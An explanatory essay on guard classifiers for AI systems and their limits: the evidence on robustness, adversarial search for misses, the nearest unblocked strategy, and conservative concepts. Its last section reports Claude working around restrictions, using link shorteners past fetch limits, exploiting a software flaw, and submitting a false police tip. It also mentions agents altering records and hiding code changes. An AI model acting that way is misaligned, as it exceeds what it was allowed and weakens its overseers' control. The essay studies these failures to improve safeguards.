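
Previous safety training made the category harder to learn. A classifier built from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained did better than one built from the version trained to be helpful and harmless. The researchers suggest that the safety-trained version already had a different idea of harm and might, for example, classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution forbids only those related to chemical weapons. An existing idea of harm helps a developer restore refusals, but it can make a category with a different boundary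 harder to learn.

False alarms were most common on difficult chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. When ordinary users asked about chemistry, the language model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness.

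The researchers also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guard without training it for the task, giving it written instructions and 32 labelled examples in its prompt. Adding examples generally helped, but it still performed worse than smaller Haiku classifiers trained on generated cases. Those classifiers also improved with more training data. The written rules replaced much of the human labelling, but the classifiers still needed a large number of generated examples.

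### Making the guard cheaper

Testers later found ways to make a harmful answer look innocent to a classifier that checked the answer without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that checks each answer together with the request. It needed 50% more compute than the older design, so they looked for ways to reduce this.

Their final system first uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity. The model already computes this activity to write its answer, so the probe takes almost no extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

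The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening.

Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position in the text in proportion to e^(*z*/τ), where *z* is the probe's averaged score for harm at that position and τ is a temperature. Contrastive training uses the same kind of softmax weighting to emphasise hard negatives. At the temperature of 1 that they used, a position with a score of 3 counts about 403 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the shared opening a low score and learn mainly from the text it scores as most harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily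 penalises a confident false alarm.

The probe was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges because more did not improve it. On a set of old attempts to defeat the guards, it did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The table compares four versions of the system. The third column shows how often paid testers found a serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

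| Version | Relative running cost | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the oldest design's rate, testers would be expected to find 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

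Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop must have come from changes other than the new design. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

### Guards that read a policy

A developer who changes the rules behind a Constitutional Classifier has to generate new cases and retrain it. Some newer guard models instead take the written policy as input each time they classify something.

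OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two classifiers, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, that anyone can download. A developer supplies a written policy and some content, and the classifier reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. If a fraud policy failed to mention relatives, the developer could add a sentence about them instead of collecting examples such as a plan to defraud an aunt of her savings.

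The guards still depended on labelled examples during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that they are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool to apply policies by rewarding correct labels. OpenAI wanted it to learn a general skill so that a new policy would not need its own training set.

OpenAI tested the guards by giving them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for every policy were right (OpenAI, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*). The larger guard got 46.3% of answers right and GPT-5 got 43.2% (Maginative, *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*).

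These scores look low partly because the test is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a guard that was right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. TechInformed reports that OpenAI says classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks. Reasoning about a written policy also takes more time and computing power, which can make it impractical to check everything this way.

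### New categories with four demonstrations

A guard that accepts written policies may still keep applying the categories it learned in training. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an image guard, giving it written definitions of eight categories absent from its list of training categories and four demonstrations for each test. The demonstrations were text descriptions based on the definitions, so making them didn't require collecting harmful images.

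The 8-billion-weight version of SafeVision did about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, and much better than two other specialised guards. Its accuracy rose with up to four demonstrations, then fell. Xu and colleagues think that too many demonstrations made it rely too heavily on the examples and generalise less well. GPT-4o's results hardly changed with the number of demonstrations. SafeVision's 2-billion-weight version did poorly with any number because it kept using its original categories.

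Some of the eight test categories, such as guns and cocaine, were not entirely new to SafeVision, because one of its training categories already covered weapons and substance abuse. Gambling and cults are better examples of unseen categories.

Xu and colleagues attribute SafeVision's flexibility to its training. They wrote six different questions and answers about each training image, because training on one question per image had made the model overfit to the guard task and stop following policies. LLaVAGuard, an earlier guard, classified none of the images correctly on two tests of categories it had not been trained on.

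### When the policy changes

A harder test changes the policy but keeps the images the same. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, made 62 pairs of nearly identical images by editing out the unsafe part of each original, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies, from level 1, which permits all the images, to level 5, which forbids even pictures of people kissing.

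The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads text and images, on one policy level each and tested each copy on all five. The scores for levels 2 to 5 are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct. Level 1 contains no violations, so its scores show accuracy instead.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
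|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on level 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on level 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning on level 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on level 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that guards lack even basic generalisation across policies. Their most dramatic evidence is the model trained on level 1, which called every image safe under every policy. But level 1 has no violations, so a model could fit all its training labels by calling every image safe, without reading the policy. A model trained only on violations could likewise fit its labels by calling every image a violation.

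The other results are less severe. After training on level 5, scores fell by only 6.8 points on level 1 and 1.4 on level 2, although the researchers describe these drops as large, and scores on levels 3 and 4 rose slightly. Training on level 4 lowered the level 5 score by 12 points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct judgements, changed scores on other levels less than fine-tuning on the same level did, but it also taught the level 5 policy less well.

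The untrained model followed some of the policies poorly. At level 5, 59% of the images were violations, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored an F1 of 74, higher than the untrained model. The untrained model's low score at level 2 may partly reflect a shortage of violations, since a few false alarms lower F1 more when violations are rare.

Piao and colleagues also made edited pairs for training. Reinforcement learning on ordinary images lowered the model's average across the five levels from 48.7 to 45.6, while training on edited pairs raised it to 49.4, a gain of only 0.7 points.

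### Adding policies to the training data

Training a guard on more policies might help it follow new ones. *UniGuard* tested this after first training a small guard without any such policies. The paper rewrote 1,000 cases from public datasets in several formats, such as a conversation or a log of an agent's tool calls, then used contrastive training to give the versions of each case similar internal representations.

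The table shows F1 scores on three tests. PolicyGuardBench measures how well a classifier judges whether an agent's actions break a written policy, and DynaBench measures the same for various interactions. ATBench contains logs of agents' actions without a separate policy for each case. PolicyGuard, in the last row, is a guard other researchers built to detect policy violations.

| Guard | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
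|---|---|---|---|
| Original small guard | 4.3 | 56.7 | 9.8 |
| Trained on the 1,000 cases | 64.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Written policies added to training | 70.3 | 75.3 | 66.5 |
| PolicyGuard | 87.6 | 72.0 | 7.1 |

Training the guard on the same cases in more formats greatly improved its scores on written policies, even though the training data contained none of those policies. Without the contrastive part of the training, the score on PolicyGuardBench was only 37.6. But part of the improvement may have come from flagging more cases. The original guard flagged very few violations on PolicyGuardBench, and if half the cases were violations, a guard that flagged everything would score 67.

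Adding written policies raised the PolicyGuardBench score by another 5.5 points, but the other two scores by less than half a point each. The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's training data and covered the same subjects as its test, so most of the benefit was limited to those subjects.

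## What happens when an optimiser searches for gaps between the examples?

Most tests of guard models use a fixed set of cases and report an average score. In use, a guard may face an optimiser, meaning anything that searches for the option that scores best on some measure. This could be a person who rewords a forbidden request until it gets an answer, or an AI agent looking for the quickest way to finish a task. A good average score doesn't show that a guard's rule will withstand either.

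### Random cases and selected cases

Suppose a guard misses one violation in 1,000. A developer who tests it on 500 random violations has a 61% chance of seeing no misses. But if someone tries *n* independent violations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Violations tried | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

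Even if the guard improved tenfold, to one miss in 10,000, someone who tried 10,000 violations would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. A guard that blocks one request will probably block a close paraphrase too, but someone who finds one miss can often find others among similar requests.

An agent can also select the cases a filter misses without trying to evade the filter. Suppose it ranks 10,000 plans for making a user money. Half are frauds, and every fraud is more profitable than any honest plan. A filter has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each fraud, so on average only about 0.1% of the remaining plans are fraudulent. But the agent picks the most profitable remaining plan, which is a fraud 99.3% of the time.

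### A classifier for injuries in fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tested a classifier on both random and selected cases. The task was to continue a short story excerpt by one sentence without injuring any character. A language model suggested sentences, and the classifier rejected any with an injury score above about 0.2%.

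This threshold was so strict that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. These rejections hardly affected the quality of the stories because the system could try another sentence, but a user whose harmless question is blocked has no such alternative.

The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction. Over three rounds, people and a language model then produced snippets that the classifier scored as safe but that might contain an injury. Contractors labelled these, and the researchers replaced some of the original snippets with them, keeping the training set the same size. The table compares the first and last versions.

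| Test | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 random ones | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a person to find a miss | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| The same, with a tool that suggests edits | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

On random cases, both versions missed about one injury in 1,200, close to the rate in the example above. People needed about twice as long to find a miss in the last version, so the extra training had helped in a way that the random test couldn't detect. But people using the tool still found a miss in the last version in less than half an hour on average.

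The misses that people found in the last version also seemed less serious. The worst in a sample from the first version implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the last version only hinted that a character's father had died. However, one researcher rated just ten snippets for each version, and the researchers found more blatant misses in their own searches.

Contractors labelled only about a third of the 18,910 added snippets as injuries. The rest were harmless snippets that resembled the classifier's mistakes. They may help explain why the classifier became harder to defeat yet did not reject more harmless text.

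Random tests also require a lot of labelling to check for very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one injury in a million, researchers would need to test it on about three million random injuries with no misses. Only 2.4% of the random snippets contained an injury, so they would have to label more than 120 million snippets.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

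The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the same problem arises when developers correct an AI system one behaviour at a time. Suppose an agent's goal is to raise money for a user, and its best plan is to talk the confused aunt into giving away her savings. The developer adds a penalty for persuading relatives to make gifts. The agent's goal hasn't changed, so it may next persuade her to make a loan that the user will never repay. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Whatever made the first plan score well, in this case the aunt's confusion, probably makes similar plans score well too.

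Douglas Lenat described an early case in which his program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that damaged warships could swap places with ships held back from the battle to carry fuel. The organisers changed the rules to make this less useful. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

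Yudkowsky's argument applies only if the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, has too many options for anyone to list, and lacks a full account of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a developer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square has the same effect, but nobody can do that for all the ways of taking someone's money.

A language model may only partly meet these conditions. Refusal training changes the model itself, whereas a penalty leaves the agent's original goal in place. A pretrained model has also learned much about what people object to, and one example can restore its refusals for many kinds of harm. But a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply, so learning what people value may not be enough.

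### Conservative concepts

In the burrito problem, a developer shows an AI five burritos and five other things, then asks it to make a burrito that is safe to eat. None of the examples contains poison, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't involve it. As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposes keeping the AI close to things people have already accepted.

The developer could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin and label it a violation. The AI may then avoid botulinum but still use ricin, and after an example with ricin it may still use radioactive iodine. The single word "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules, and any poison could be of a kind missing from the examples.

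Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should instead learn a conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the examples and accepts as little else as possible. Suppose a person accepts the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 but rejects 4 and 14. Four rules that fit are:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Largest number it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Unlimited | None |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
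| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

If the AI's goal is to find the largest acceptable number, the first rule lets it choose a number arbitrarily far from the examples. Under any of the other rules, it chooses 19, which the person has already accepted. The last rule is the narrowest, but an AI that learned the equivalent rule for burritos could only make exact copies of the five it had seen. Yudkowsky therefore wants the rule to be simple as well as narrow.

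This approach relies mainly on permitted examples, as anomaly detectors do when they draw a tight boundary around normal data. Ordinary burritos don't contain ricin, so a narrow rule can exclude it even if the developer never thinks of it.

A poisoned burrito can look like a safe one, so the concept has to cover the ingredients as well as the appearance. Yudkowsky would also make the AI's plans conservative. The AI would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them instead of inventing a new way to assemble the molecules, and it could ask a person to approve any unusual step. But a conservative AI would reject many harmless new ideas, and it might need very many permitted examples to learn a useful range of behaviour.

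Yudkowsky acknowledges that a strong optimiser might still find something dangerous inside a narrow concept. Nobody has approved 17, for example, but the first three rules in the table all accept it. If 17 is dangerous and scores best on the AI's measure, the AI will choose it. A narrower concept contains fewer such cases, but a longer search can still find one. If one accepted option in a million is dangerous, a search through ten million independent options will almost certainly include a dangerous one.

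### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the learning algorithm could handle much of this without a special method for narrowing concepts. In an online discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to count as one.

Yudkowsky replied that this might not be conservative. If the rejected examples include stale burritos, the AI might make something far fresher than any real burrito. It might also make a strange object that tricks people into feeling certain it is a burrito.

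The first objection depends on which meanings the AI considers. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to "any burrito that isn't stale" and 30% to "a burrito of ordinary freshness". A normal fresh burrito fits both meanings, so it is certain to be acceptable, while the strangely fresh one has only a 70% chance. The AI therefore makes the normal one. If the AI doesn't consider the second meaning, the two burritos score the same. Yudkowsky accepted that considering enough meanings might make the AI conservative in practice.

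In a later comment, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope that the AI will extend the concept from examples as they intended, and Christiano felt "hopeless" about this. In the second, a burrito is whatever a particular judge would accept given enough time, and people can run the judge. If a narrow concept such as "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI optimising for the judge's approval can learn and use it without any special training.

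Yudkowsky questioned whether such a judge could exist. The AI might take control of the system that delivers the ratings, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about.

Christiano thought the main question was how powerful the judge must be. If the judge has to be far more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos, building it looks very hard. If it needs only a modest advantage, it could check a random 1% of the burritos. If each check used 50 times as much computing power as the AI used on each burrito, checking would increase the total computing power used by only half. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but said the biggest open problem for this approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

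Random checks can train an AI that doesn't know which burritos the judge will examine. But checking 1% of burritos would miss a single poisoned one 99% of the time, so it offers little protection if one failure is a disaster. Christiano later proposed the project that became Redwood's injury classifier. Ziegler and colleagues also assumed that people could recognise a failure but couldn't check every output, and they used the classifier to filter the rest.

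### Learning from patches

Stuart Armstrong proposed treating each correction as evidence of what the person who made it wanted. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner adds a patch, a rule against breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase, gets another patch, and breaks a red vase. Armstrong would have the robot infer from what the patches have in common that it shouldn't break any vases. The larger hope is that, with enough patches, an AI could infer very different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning children.

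The way people write patches somewhat supports this idea. The owner writes one only after the robot breaks something, so the lack of a patch about windows may mean only that the robot hasn't broken a window yet. A robot that understood this, like the babysitter who knew that the children never touched juice, would have no reason to settle on a narrow rule about vases.

But the patches are a poor set of examples in other ways. If the robot always moves to the nearest unpatched behaviour, each new violation differs from the last in only one respect, such as colour. In the earlier calculation with 20 features, three of which matter, a teacher can rule out all 17 irrelevant ones with a single well-chosen second violation. Patches that change one feature at a time would take 17 violations after the first, and something would break each time.

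Patches also include no examples of permitted actions, so the robot could satisfy them all by refusing to clean near shelves. To prevent this, its owner would have to show it permitted actions too, such as dusting a vase or throwing away one that is already broken.

The robot must also rule out "white, blue and red vases" as the intended rule. Children can usually do this because they know why people mind when something breaks. A child who gets told off for breaking a white vase doesn't assume that breaking a blue one is allowed. A pretrained language model may have learned enough about people to make similar inferences.

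Some wrong rules are harder to eliminate. Armstrong worried that an AI might learn to manipulate the people who correct it. An owner can correct a robot only for the breakages they notice, so "don't break vases if the owner will find out" fits every correction as well as "don't break vases" does. To show the robot which rule is right, the owner would have to correct it for a breakage it expected to stay hidden.

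Training may reduce a known failure without reducing others. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog say the company substantially reduced misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests, but they also describe newer cases in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Because the situations were different, these cases don't show that training moved the misbehaviour from one form to another.

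### Familiar dangers in new places

An agent can even fail to avoid a danger that it has met many times. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on small mazes, each with one goal and one square of lava. An agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for entering the lava. Agents that performed perfectly in their training mazes still entered the lava in some new ones, even after training on 1,000 mazes. The new mazes came from the same random process as the training mazes and contained no new kind of danger.

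Two changes reduced accidents. One was to average the judgements of nine separately trained agents. An agent that always takes the move it values most tends to select moves it overvalues, and averaging can cancel some of these errors. In one maze, one of the nine agents would have walked into the lava, but acting on the average of all nine avoided it.

The other change added a classifier trained on records of past moves and accidents. When the classifier blocked a move, the agent tried the move it valued next most highly. This prevented accidents, but with more than 100 training mazes, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than those without it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

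Combining agents made little difference in CoinRun, a game where the agent must jump over lava. In the mazes, the accident happens immediately after the bad move, but in CoinRun the agent takes off several steps before it lands. Disagreement among five agents did help predict an accident one step ahead, especially when they had trained on only ten levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an agent could use such a warning to ask a person for help, but by then a CoinRun agent may already be in mid-air and unable to avoid the lava.

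In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) had agents plan further ahead. The agents practised in varied simulations, where they learned which situations were catastrophic and how uncertain their predictions were. In a new setting, they avoided actions that might lead to a catastrophe. They had fewer failures and earned more reward than agents trained with other methods of adaptation. This resembles Yudkowsky's conservative planning, but the agents first needed a safe place to experience catastrophes.

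### When Claude works around restrictions

Language models that act as agents also look for other routes when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
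- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The shortened links closely match the nearest unblocked strategy. When a limit blocked one route to a page, Claude kept the same task and found another route nearby.

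However, these restrictions were not examples labelled as violations. Claude may have treated some of them as technical faults to fix, as a programmer would, rather than as signs that someone wanted it to stop. A list of incidents also can't show how often Claude did stop. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect.

One incident Fortune describes looks less like a workaround. In July, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Few web pages contain a form where an invented answer could interfere with a murder investigation, but a model that acts on enough random pages will eventually reach one.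 A large number of actions can therefore expose a rare gap even if nothing is searching for it.

Recognising the danger doesn't always make a model stop. In a separate assessment of more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic edited parts of a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that it was acting in the real world. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Anthropic notes that the models kept to the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop.

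Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Without access to real websites, nobody has to predict which actions on them would be harmful.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Kenton and colleagues' classifier instead let the agent try its next choice after a block. If a classifier misses one violation in 1,000, an agent that can make 100 independent attempts has a 9.5% chance of getting one through. If the first block ends the task, the chance is about 0.1%, but every false alarm also ends the user's task.
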